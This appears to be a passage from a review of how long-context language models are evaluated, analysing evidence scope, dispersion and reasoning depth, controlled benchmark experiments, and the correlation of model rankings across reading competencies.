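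Some sources already identify the evidence. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted relevant passages, and the researchers expanded each one to its full paragraph or table. Gemini 3.7 Flash then tried to answer each question three times from these passages alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly every time.

This check shows that the evidence is sufficient, but not that all of it is necessary. The extraction instructions ask for any passage that might help, even loosely related ones. For HotpotQA, the researchers count the entire original short context as evidence, although an answer may need only part of it. The scope figures are therefore probably too high. The selection may also favour questions whose evidence is easy to collect. Only five questions from ETHIC passed the filters, and the researchers dropped them because there were too few, so LURCH probably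 contains few questions that need most of a text.

To measure depth, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each received the question, the correct answer and the evidence, and wrote out the steps that connect them. Their depths matched for 65.6% of the questions and differed by one step for 31.6%, but the rank correlation was only 0.48.

Two people then compared the models' work on 40 questions, including 20 on which the depths differed. One person accepted both versions for 18 of these 20, while the other preferred Gemini's version for 14 and GPT's for three. The researchers used Gemini's depths from then on. The number of steps evidently depends a good deal on who counts them, and counting errors tend to make the effect of depth look smaller than it is.

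The median text has 103,000 tokens, and the evidence makes up 0.66% of it, or very roughly 700 tokens. This is far below the coverage figures from Lee and colleagues, partly because their method counts whole chunks and their judge includes anything a reader might need to consider. In 11% of the questions, all the evidence is in one block. The others have a median dispersion of 0.39. About 65% of the questions have a depth of 2 or more, so about a third only require looking something up, despite the attempt to exclude simple tasks.

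### How the measures relate to scores

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, with the full text in context. The average score was about 85%. To estimate the effect of each property while holding the others constant, they fitted the following model:

expected score = σ(a + b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

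The term a accounts for some tasks being easier than others, and b accounts for some models being better than others. The four x values are the question's length, scope, dispersion and depth on a logarithmic scale. A negative β means that scores fall as the corresponding property increases.

The table shows the predicted change in score when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task, averaged over all questions.

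| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

All four effects are in the expected direction, and scope and depth matter about as much as length. This supports the view that length is an incomplete measure of difficulty. The effects are small, though, at one to two points each. Adding the three new properties to a prediction based on the task, the model and the length reduces the error in predicted scores by only 0.58%.

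The order of the effects is also uncertain because their intervals overlap. In addition, eight of the 17 tasks have the same depth at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so they count as zero in the average effect of depth. In the other nine tasks, depth has the largest effect, at −3.02 points, followed by scope at −2.72, length at −2.12 and dispersion at −0.77.

The effect of scope reverses for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 1.55 points higher on questions with larger scope (interval 0.42 to 2.68). This may be because more evidence sometimes means more places to find the same answer. Goldman and colleagues treat such repetition as making information easier to find, but the scope formula counts every repeat as more evidence.

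Added length lowers scores more when the evidence is broad or dispersed. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowers the score by 2.01 points for questions with high dispersion and 1.13 points for those with low dispersion. The drops are 1.64 points for high scope and 0.75 for low scope. Qin and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is widely dispersed, but a two-point drop is hardly sharp. The difference between high-depth and low-depth questions could be due to chance.

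Score gaps are larger when questions combine several demands. Relative to the task average, models scored 6.5 points lower on questions in the top third of their task for both scope and dispersion than on questions in the bottom third for both. Scope and dispersion have a correlation of 0.55, although Goldman and colleagues present them as independent.

Scores were lowest on questions with high dispersion and high depth, at 8.0 points below average. But 62% of these questions come from SciTrek. Without SciTrek, the gap between high and low depth among highly dispersed questions shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.8, so the low scores may be due more to that task than to the combination of dispersion and depth.

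The researchers compared existing questions without altering them, so they can't show that scope, dispersion or depth caused the lower scores. A question about forty figures may also involve harder arithmetic or a less familiar subject than a question about two. Qin and colleagues suggest varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning the same.

### The same measures in training data

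The examples that help teach models to answer questions about long texts also seem to use little of each text. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 examples from each of seven training datasets and had a model trace every sentence of the answer back to the text. On average, the answers drew on 12.1% of the chunks in a document. A document ten times as long had only about 40% more chunks with evidence. Belcak and colleagues similarly found that conversations did not grow in proportion to the documents.

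About 43% of the answers contained no intermediate step, and the number of steps had almost no correlation (0.07) with the number of pieces of evidence. This measure of depth counts the steps written in the answer, so a difficult question with a terse answer would have a low depth. It also excludes steps that only reword earlier ones. Without this rule, 486 answers with a depth of 1 would have had a depth of at least 3.

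They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on two sets of examples from the same pool, one with answers that needed more evidence and more steps. The model's average score on six benchmarks, including LongBench and LongBench v2, was 56.9 after training on that set and 55.7 after training on the other. Because the sets differed in both evidence and steps, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

### From measurements to competencies

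Questions about the footbridge file show that the measures don't correspond exactly to identification, integration and inference. The depths in the table follow the rules in LURCH.

| Question | Competency | Sentences needed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the budget for the Harrow Street footbridge? | Identification | 1 | 1 |
| What was its budget, and when did it open? | Integration | 2 | 1 |
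| By how much did it exceed its budget? | Integration | 2 | 2 |
| Could the public cross it in 2020? | Inference | 1 | 2 |
| Which footbridge had to close on 14 November 2022? | Inference | 3 | 3 |
| Who designed the Harrow Street footbridge? | Absence detection | 0 | Undefined |

Integration always needs at least two pieces of evidence, so the number of pieces separates it from identification better than scope does. One long paragraph can have a larger scope than two short sentences. Inference raises the depth because the reader has to use the facts after finding them. But subtraction also raises the depth, so a depth of 2 can't distinguish the integration question about the overrun from the inference question about 2020. Some disagreements over depth may come from questions like the one about the budget and opening date, since an annotator could count combining the two facts as an extra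 step.

Absence detection doesn't fit the scheme. There is no evidence, so dispersion can't be calculated from the first and last pieces, yet a reader may have to check the entire text to be sure that the answer isn't there.

The formulas also leave out much of what makes identification difficult. Goldman and colleagues use dispersion more loosely, to include wording that makes evidence hard to find. If a log said only that "the longer crossing was shut", a search for "footbridge" and "close" would miss it, but the sentence would be in the same position and so contribute the same amount to dispersion under the formulas. Tests such as NoLiMa examine this difficulty separately by using questions that share few words with the needle.

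The formulas also don't account for similar distractors. In the footbridge file, the sum for the Mill Lane repairs is a troublesome distractor, but it counts the same as a paragraph about school meals. *LongCrafter* (2026), which describes a way of creating training questions, has a model rate the strength of the distractors, the spread of the evidence and the amount of calculation. Such ratings are less precise than a token count, but they include the strength of the distractors, which can't be worked out from the positions of the evidence.

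## Experiments that change one demand at a time

Qin and colleagues compared existing questions, which differ in many ways besides scope, dispersion and depth, including subject and style. Other researchers write or generate the questions themselves, so they can hold most of a task fixed and change one demand, such as the operation, the wording of the evidence or the length of the text. Most of these experiments use artificial texts, because it is hard to add a reasoning step to a question about *War and Peace* and keep everything else the same.

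### Different operations on texts of the same length

RULER has 13 artificial tasks, which a program can generate at any length. They fall into four groups: retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering (*Predicting Future Utility*, 2026). *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes items from the first three groups. In a simple retrieval item, one sentence assigns a "magic number" to a key word, and the rest of the text repeats that the grass is green. In one aggregation item, the text is a list of words, ten of which appear 30 times each and the rest three times each, and the model has to pick out the ten. In a tracing item, one line gives a variable a value, later lines set other variables equal to earlier ones, and the model has to follow the chain.

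*RULER* (2024) tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. All had perfect results on the ordinary needle test, but almost all lost accuracy on the other tasks as the text grew. Some copied from the text or answered from memory. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that some later reasoning models also declined with length, with o3-mini's average falling from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 65.4% at 128,000 and DeepSeek-R1's from 98.5% to 85.1%. These averages combine results from all the operations, so they don't show which one failed.

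*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) compares how one small model, Qwen3-8B, handles three operations, with 30 trials at each length. The model had to repeat four planted strings, name the most common words in a list, or follow a variable through six updates, each depending on the one before.

| Length in tokens | Four planted strings | Most common words | Six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
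| 2,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 28,000 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The fall to 90% in the word task is a difference of two trials and could easily be chance, but the fall to about 30% in tracking is far too large to be chance. Counting words requires the whole list, while tracking requires only a few lines, so for this model the number of dependent steps seems to have mattered more than the amount of evidence. The error rate at each step need not be high, because errors compound, as they do when a model has to find several statements. A model that got each step right 82% of the time would complete only 30% of the chains.

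However, the tasks differ in more than the operation, because they came from different programs with different scoring rules, and a planted string probably stands out more than a variable update does. Two larger models from the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, made no tracking errors at any tested length. The experiment is good evidence that a model can retrieve perfectly and still fail at tracking, but not that six steps are difficult for models in general.

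Verma also describes how easily a test can vary two things by accident. In an early version of the needle task, the model found every needle in 25% of trials with four needles and 85% of trials with eight, although eight should be harder. With eight needles, the program had put more of them near the end of the text, so Verma discarded the results and fixed the positions.

*RULERv2*, the 2025 successor to RULER, makes the comparison more systematic. It has three families of tasks (needles with several keys, needles with several values, and questions about several documents), and each progresses from basic retrieval to problem solving. If a model passes the early tasks in a family but fails the later ones, the cause is probably something the later tasks add. All 31 models lost accuracy as inputs got longer, including those with million-token windows. Even the best open models had trouble with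 basic retrieval and copying, which also lowered their scores on the harder tasks.

Models did better on RULERv2 when they retrieved the evidence first and then solved the problem. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* that reasoning can help with retrieval itself. Models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed some other basic cases, but could handle them when prompts led them through enough written steps. Failures of retrieval and reasoning are therefore not always separate.

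### Evidence in different words

NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes most of the words shared by the question and the needle, which let a model find the needle by matching. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is still one name from one sentence, so a labeller would probably call this identification. But recognising the sentence as evidence requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden and inferring that someone who lives next door has been to the city.

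*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, the easier of RULER's question-answering tasks.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
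| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

When the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by more than half on NoLiMa but only by about a tenth on QA-1. The two tests have different texts and questions, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Both models also did badly on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, which suggests that much of the difficulty has little to do with length.

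A small model might fail on NoLiMa because it doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is. The benchmark is sensitive to such gaps because it reuses a small set of needles. *HeadMem* (2026), for example, takes 58 combinations of needle and question from it and repeats them at five positions. But missing knowledge can't be the only problem. The paper on RoPE modulation raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5% by adjusting how the model represents the positions of words, which presumably taught it no new facts.

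*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* uses NoLiMa needles in a more controlled way. In one needle, Stuart has been vegan for years. The direct question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the indirect question is who cannot eat Brandade, a dish made with salted cod. Both questions rely on the same evidence, but the indirect one also requires knowing what Brandade contains. Another version adds a second sentence to the text that supplies this fact. This removes the need for outside knowledge, but it also changes the task from identification to integration.

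### The same evidence in a longer text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, kept each problem the same and changed only the amount of text around it. They put the information needed to solve a short problem at the start, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word and counted only exact matches as correct.

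With 30,000 tokens of essays added to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 97% of the problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same share as without the essays. But its accuracy in answering the problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Another task lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. Mistral-7B could recite 99% of these lists, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%.

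The essays could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then hid the filler from the attention mechanism, so the model could draw only on the evidence and the question, which stayed just as far apart. Finally, they put the spaces before the evidence, so the question came directly after it. The table shows the changes in score for Llama-3.1-8B with 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points. The scores without filler varied by up to about two points between runs.

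| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Hidden filler between | Spaces before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

Distraction evidently explains part of the loss, since the essays lowered scores more than the spaces did on every task. But the model still lost 7 to 20 points when the filler was blank and the evidence was right next to the question. Du and colleagues link this loss to training, in which models see some positions in a text much more often than others.

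The larger models in the study were much less sensitive. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 points on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on the sums and gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, but the lower score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the required form. Output problems like this can have very large effects on scores. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to eight tokens per answer, it scored 0.08% on GSM8K, compared with 93.18% when it could write 1,024.

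"Perfect retrieval" shows only that a model can reproduce the evidence when asked, not that it used the evidence properly when it solved the problem in a separate run. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recital alone. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Shortening the text probably accounts for most of the gain, but reciting must also have helped a little, because accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.2% on problems with no filler.

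### Measuring the loss relative to short texts

An average over long texts can't show whether a model reads long texts badly or is just weak at the task. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, try to separate the two. For each item, they take an article with a known answer and add other articles of the same kind until the text reaches the required length. They drop questions that a model can answer without the text. They then compute

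base ability = (S₂ₖ + S₄ₖ + S₆ₖ) / 3

LongScore at length *l* = (S*ₗ* − base ability) / base ability,

where S is the model's score at a given length in tokens. A LongScore of −20% means that the model loses a fifth of its short-text score. The table averages the results over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average on long texts | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
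| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B ranks first by the ordinary average but last by LongScore, and Llama-3.1-8B moves from third to first. This may be partly because the Qwen models were built for 32,000 tokens and needed an extension to reach 128,000, while Llama-3.1-8B supports 128,000 by default.

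LongScore is useful for comparing methods of extending a context window, but it is a poor way to choose a model. Someone with a long report to read would still do better with Qwen2.5-14B, which has the higher score on long texts. LongScore ranks Llama-3.2-1B second, although that model has the lowest scores on both short and long texts.

The formula also doesn't correct for guessing. It gives a loss of 38% for Llama-3.1-8B's fall on MMLU from 63.2% to 39.0%, but the loss is 63% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores. A weak model's score on a multiple-choice test is already close to the guessing rate and can't fall much further, so longer inputs seem to affect it little.

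### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aimed to score access to evidence separately from its use. They wrote 483 questions about a collection of 160,280 documents totaling 326 million tokens, and looked for near misses, such as a document with the right subject but the wrong year. A language model then checked each candidate document. If a candidate contradicted the answer, the researchers dropped the question. Candidates that supported the answer were counted as additional evidence, and the rest became distractors. Without this check, a search program could lose marks for finding a valid source.

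The researchers measured access by testing search programs on collections of increasing size. The one that found the most evidence, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned an average of 93% of the necessary documents in its top ten results when the collection had 64,000 tokens, and 68% when it had 326 million. On questions that need several documents, it found all of them 80% of the time in the small collection and 30% in the large one. The researchers measured use by giving long-context models an entire collection and having another model rate their answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.55 with 64,000 tokens and 3.28 with a million.

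This design is weak because only search programs have access scores and only long-context models have answer scores. When Gemini 3 Pro gives a poor answer, it is unclear whether it missed the right document or misused it. Lin and colleagues describe a way for long-context models to list the documents they consider relevant, but report no scores from it. They conclude that the main bottleneck is telling similar documents apart, not length alone. However, their larger collections are both longer and richer in similar documents, so the experiment can't separate these effects. Gemini 3 Pro also lost 1.45 marks out of 5 at 64,000 tokens, but only another 0.27 when the length increased to a million.

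*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* comes closer to separating finding information from using it, because the same model must give both the answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. The researchers score the answer, the lines, and whether both are correct. On 50 questions about news articles, each requiring two to four facts, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly but gave both the right answer and every required line for only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%.

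These gaps probably overstate how often the models answered without the evidence. A model gets no credit for the lines it cites if it omits even one, even if it used that line to answer. It may also not need a line whose content it learned in training. In the NoLiMa version with two planted sentences, GPT-4o cited the one about the person in 71% of cases but the one about the food in only 21%, presumably because it had already learned that a cappuccino contains milk.

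To make the model rely on the text, the researchers also planted false statements, such as that falafel contains minced lamb. GLM-5.2, an open model, gave the expected answer in 79% of cases with true statements and 72% with false ones, and usually cited the right lines. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 28% to 8%. Some of the errors on false statements may reflect reasonable doubt, which RGB's counterfactual testbed would reward.

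Asking for evidence can also change the answer, so scores with and without citations are not interchangeable. On the questions about news articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 68% correctly when asked for the answer alone and 82% when asked to cite lines as well. GPT-5 gained four points and Gemini 3 Flash lost two, but with 50 questions either change could be chance. The example format shown to the models puts the lines before the answer, so citing may work rather like the recital in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

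### Is the problem retrieval or reading?

Du and colleagues found that models did worse on long texts even when retrieval was perfect, using "retrieval" for a model's ability to repeat evidence that is already in its context. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, the word refers to the search step of a retrieval pipeline, so its title does not contradict that finding.

That search step often missed some of the necessary facts. Across 2,255 questions about news articles, the top ten passages contained at least one of the necessary facts 82% of the time but all of them only 19% of the time. GPT-5 answered 60% of the 50 test questions correctly with ten passages, compared with 86% when it received every necessary article in full along with 20 others. This comparison favours the full articles, because the search covered all 609 articles in the collection. Another comparison, on only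 38 answerable questions about scientific papers, used the same 11 papers for search and for full text. Five models scored between 5 and 13 points higher with the full text than with the better of two search methods.

The papers therefore mostly measure different things, and both results can be true. If a search of the footbridge file returns the approved budget but not the final cost, no model can work out the overrun from the results, however well it reads. A model might instead have both figures in its context and be able to repeat them, but get the subtraction wrong when the file is longer. Du and colleagues describe this kind of failure, and better search would not prevent it unless it also shortened the text.

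The three models tested on the news questions got between 14% and 22% of them wrong even with every necessary article in the context. Search can't be responsible for those errors, so "not reading" is still too strong a conclusion.

The papers do overlap on one question, whether length alone lowers accuracy. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes a test in which a model has to combine two planted facts, such as which company launched a fitness band and where that company is based. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or very roughly 200,000 tokens. These results differ sharply from those for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are much newer and stronger, and the distractors were easy to tell from the evidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 also lost no accuracy on simple sums in the study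 by Du and colleagues. Length by itself probably lowers accuracy seriously in small or older models, and much less in leading ones when the task is easy.

### Do artificial texts resemble real reading?

People rarely need to find a magic number hidden among filler sentences about green grass, or read a problem followed by 30,000 blank spaces. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced NoCha, argues, as Zhou and colleagues do, that planted evidence is easier to find when the surrounding text is unrelated. It also argues that relying on a planted "needle" limits how much evidence a question can require, and that artificial tasks are a poor substitute for real ones.

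Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, accept much of this criticism but try to keep the control that artificial texts allow. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, consists of invented biographies written in ordinary sentences, such as one saying that Andrew Xavier Jimenez collects radio-controlled models. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 biographies. One or more of these biographies contain the evidence needed to answer a question, so the evidence resembles the surrounding text. The researchers can then change one demand at a time.

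| Version | What the model has to do | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give one person's hobby, birthplace or other detail | Identification |
| Several people | Give details of two, five or ten people | Several identifications |
| Paraphrase | Find a detail in more varied wording | Identification with less word matching |
| Pronoun | Find a detail in a self-introduction that gives the name only at the start | Identification across sentences |
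| Calculation | Give the age difference between two people | Integration |
| Ranking | Put two or five people in order of age | Integration |
| Linked people | Find a birthplace described only as the same as another person's | Integration in dependent steps |
| Missing detail | Answer if the detail is there, and say so if it is not | Identification and absence detection |

In the last version, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly when the relevant sentence is present and declines to answer when that sentence is removed, so a model that refuses every question gets no credit.

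The researchers tested 18 models, all from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models averaged more than 85% on the finding tasks, but the highest average on the reasoning tasks was 66.5%. Most models could calculate an age difference but were much worse at ordering people by age, although both tasks require the same facts and similar arithmetic. Some, including Qwen2.5-7B, did better on age differences than on finding two details, even though the calculation also requires finding two details. This is possible because ages are numbers, which these models found more easily than hobbies or cities. Tests that use numbers as needles may therefore make identification look easier than it is.

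The researchers also tested the objection about unrelated text by keeping the relevant biographies and replacing the others with the essays used in many needle tests. One version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays when it had to find one detail. With more details to find, the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9%. The objection is evidently right about ordinary needle tests. However, the other biographies resemble the evidence in content as well as style, which makes them stronger distractors. In a separate experiment at a fixed length, accuracy fell as more of the other biographies mentioned the same kind of detail, so strong distractors probably explain much of the gap.

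Researchers can also use artificial tests to make comparisons during training. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B at intervals while its developers extended its context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Its ability to find details improved quickly and peaked after about 4,000 steps, but its accuracy on the reasoning tasks other than age differences stayed at around 10%. The model also became worse at citing the right biography and at admitting that a detail was missing.

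Across 12 models, LongBioBench scores correlated more strongly with scores on *HELMET* (2024), which includes more realistic tasks, than with scores on RULER (0.85 versus 0.56). But the biographies are still far from natural texts. Each sentence follows a template and states one fact, and the hardest questions require little more than comparing ages. None of the questions resembles PRELUDE's task of judging a character's backstory against a whole novel.

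## Scores by competency: do they measure different abilities?

A controlled experiment can show that a particular model handles one demand well and another badly. Comparing scores across many models helps show whether the competencies are separate abilities. If they are, a model that leads on identification should sometimes trail on inference. If they all reflect one general ability, models should rank in much the same order on every competency.

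### SciCUEval's scores for 18 models

SciCUEval lets us compare competencies because Yu and colleagues wrote each question to test one competency and scored each competency separately. In 2025 they tested 18 models, all now well behind the leaders. The absence-detection score is the percentage of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer, and the other scores are accuracy. The table shows eight of the models.

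| Model | Identification | Integration | Inference | Absence detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.13% | 72.78% | 79.44% | 11.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.80% | 49.80% | 60.53% | 6.05% |
| GPT-4o | 89.72% | 54.90% | 65.97% | 19.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.29% | 53.87% | 64.38% | 43.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.95% | 50.85% | 47.29% | 49.10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.61% | 54.16% | 58.52% | 7.16% |
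| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 45.49% | 22.23% | 46.40% | 19.31% |
| ChemLLM-7B-Chat | 20.29% | 16.85% | 7.57% | 4.09% |

The 18 models average 68% on identification, 41% on integration and 48% on inference. Fourteen of them score lower on integration than on inference, so for most of them the tasks do not get steadily harder in that order.

Inference isn't necessarily easier than integration in general, even though its scores are higher. At least some inference questions are multiple choice, so guessing helps. Also, about 31% of inference questions are about research texts, compared with 18% of integration questions, and these texts come with far fewer distractors than the tables and knowledge graphs. Integration scores may therefore be lower partly because the evidence is harder to find.

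### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how far two rankings agree. To calculate it, rank the *n* models from best to worst on each of two competencies, and let *d* be the difference between a model's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. DeepSeek-V3, for example, ranks second on identification and seventh on integration, so its *d*² is 25. Across all 18 models the squared differences add up to 92, so ρ = 1 − 552 / 5,814 = 0.91. The second column of figures leaves out the four models that their developers specialised for science.

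| Competencies | All 18 models | Without the four science models |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and integration | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Identification and inference | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Integration and inference | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Identification and absence detection | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integration and absence detection | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Inference and absence detection | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three coefficients are high, but a few very weak models raise them. The four science models rank last on both identification and integration, which increases the agreement between the two rankings regardless of how the other 14 models perform.

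Mislabelled questions could also make the competencies look more alike than they are, because each score would then include some questions that test another competency. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) asked GPT-4o to write school reading questions that required particular types of inference. Experts judged 93.8% of the questions good enough to use, but only 42.6% matched the type requested. These types are narrower than SciCUEval's competencies, and reviewers checked SciCUEval's questions for the intended competency, so SciCUEval's error rate is probably much lower. Ma and colleagues also had two people independently classify 192 questions written by human experts, and the two agreed on 86%. SciCUEval has no comparable agreement figure.

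Even if the labels were perfect, identification and integration scores should correlate, because a model can't combine facts that it hasn't found. We would therefore expect a high correlation whether the scores measure a single general ability or two abilities, one of which depends on the other.

Some models rank differently depending on the competency tested. DeepSeek-V3 beats Llama 4 Maverick by 13 points on identification but trails it by more than four on integration. With about 3,000 integration questions, the integration gap is too large to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fifth on identification but eleventh on inference, so identification scores could be a poor guide to choosing a model for inference.

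Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 helps show the effect of reasoning, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and trained R1 to reason at length. R1 is 23 points ahead on integration, 19 on inference and only 3 on identification, but V3 had little room to improve on identification. The benefit is more even when measured by errors. R1 makes 36% fewer errors than V3 on identification, 46% fewer on integration and 48% fewer on inference. On absence detection, R1 makes only 6% fewer errors.

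Absence detection has the weakest correlations with the other competencies. With only 18 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.42 is very roughly −0.1 to 0.75. Several models come from the same developer, so the 18 cases are not independent.

### Rankings on other long-context benchmarks

*HELMET* covers more varied tasks, in seven categories that include recall of planted facts, questions about long documents, summaries, and classification from many examples. It also compared how 35 models ranked at 128,000 tokens on synthetic tasks, such as needle tests, and on realistic ones. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks.

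The basic needle test is a weak predictor partly because most models score close to either 100% or zero, so it does little to rank them. A RULER task with distracting needles spreads the models out more and predicts better. HotpotQA, with distractors that a search program picked for relevance, predicts better still. The paper concludes that simple synthetic tasks are poor predictors of real-world performance. That conclusion is fair for choosing between two similar models, but a correlation near 0.8 is enough to tell strong models from weak ones.

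The paper also reports that scores in different categories often correlate poorly. Among the 22 models in its main results, recall of planted facts has a rank correlation of 0.60 with summarising at 128,000 tokens, but only 0.23 with classification from examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.2% on recall and 28.1% on classification, while Mistral-Nemo scored 14.6% and 84.0%.

This is a much clearer separation than any in SciCUEval, and it bears on whether classification from examples is an identification task. It may be one, since on BANKING77, one of the classification datasets, a model seems to do well by finding a few similar examples. Classification and recall could both be identification tasks and still rank models very differently. A recall task usually has only one correct needle, which the model must copy exactly, whereas a classification prompt with thousands of examples contains many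 suitable ones, so a model can overlook most of them and still answer correctly.

Results on LongBench suggest the opposite. In *MiniLongBench*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark's 4,750 questions to 237. They fitted a statistical model that describes each question and each language model by a short list of numbers, grouped questions with similar numbers, and kept one from each group. Across more than 60 language models, the ranking on the small set correlated at 0.95 with the ranking on the full benchmark. The correlation rose to 0.97 when they used answers to the small set to estimate full LongBench scores.

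They also removed 95% to 99% of the questions at random and found that many of the remaining sets still gave similar model rankings. This somewhat overstates the similarity, because they drew 10,000 random sets and analysed only the 7,500 that agreed best with the full benchmark.

MiniLongBench shows that most LongBench questions are redundant for ranking models. It doesn't show that the categories are redundant, because its 237 questions still cover all 21 datasets. Comparing the categories with each other is a better test, and Huang and colleagues give category scores for 19 models. Questions about single documents, which mainly test identification, have a rank correlation of 0.97 with questions about several documents, which mainly test integration. The correlation with code completion is lower, at 0.75.

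As in SciCUEval, weak models explain some of this agreement. Ten of the 19 have context windows of 8,000 tokens or fewer, and a model that can't fit the text in its window will do badly on both kinds of question. Among the other nine, the correlation between scores on the two kinds is 0.88. The scores may also be estimates from the statistical model, which uses the same ten numbers to describe a language model in every category. That could make the categories look more alike.

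### Testing the steps of comprehension

An answer can be right for the wrong reason, so Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, test steps of reading instead of final answers. They use 4,682 items from 12 datasets to test five skills:

- **Locating:** finding the one sentence that supports an answer.
- **Inferring:** finding all of the sentences that together support an answer, which is closer to integration as SciCUEval defines it.
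- **Connecting:** choosing the right sentences to fill gaps in a document.
- **Organising:** putting subheadings in the right places.
- **Selecting:** picking out the key sentences.

On average, the four 2024 models tested identified the right sentence for 93.55% of locating questions, but the right set of sentences for only 37.38% of inferring questions. Having to find two sentences instead of one can't account for this drop, because a model that found each sentence 93.55% of the time, independently, would find both about 88% of the time. However, a model also fails a question if it lists one sentence too many.

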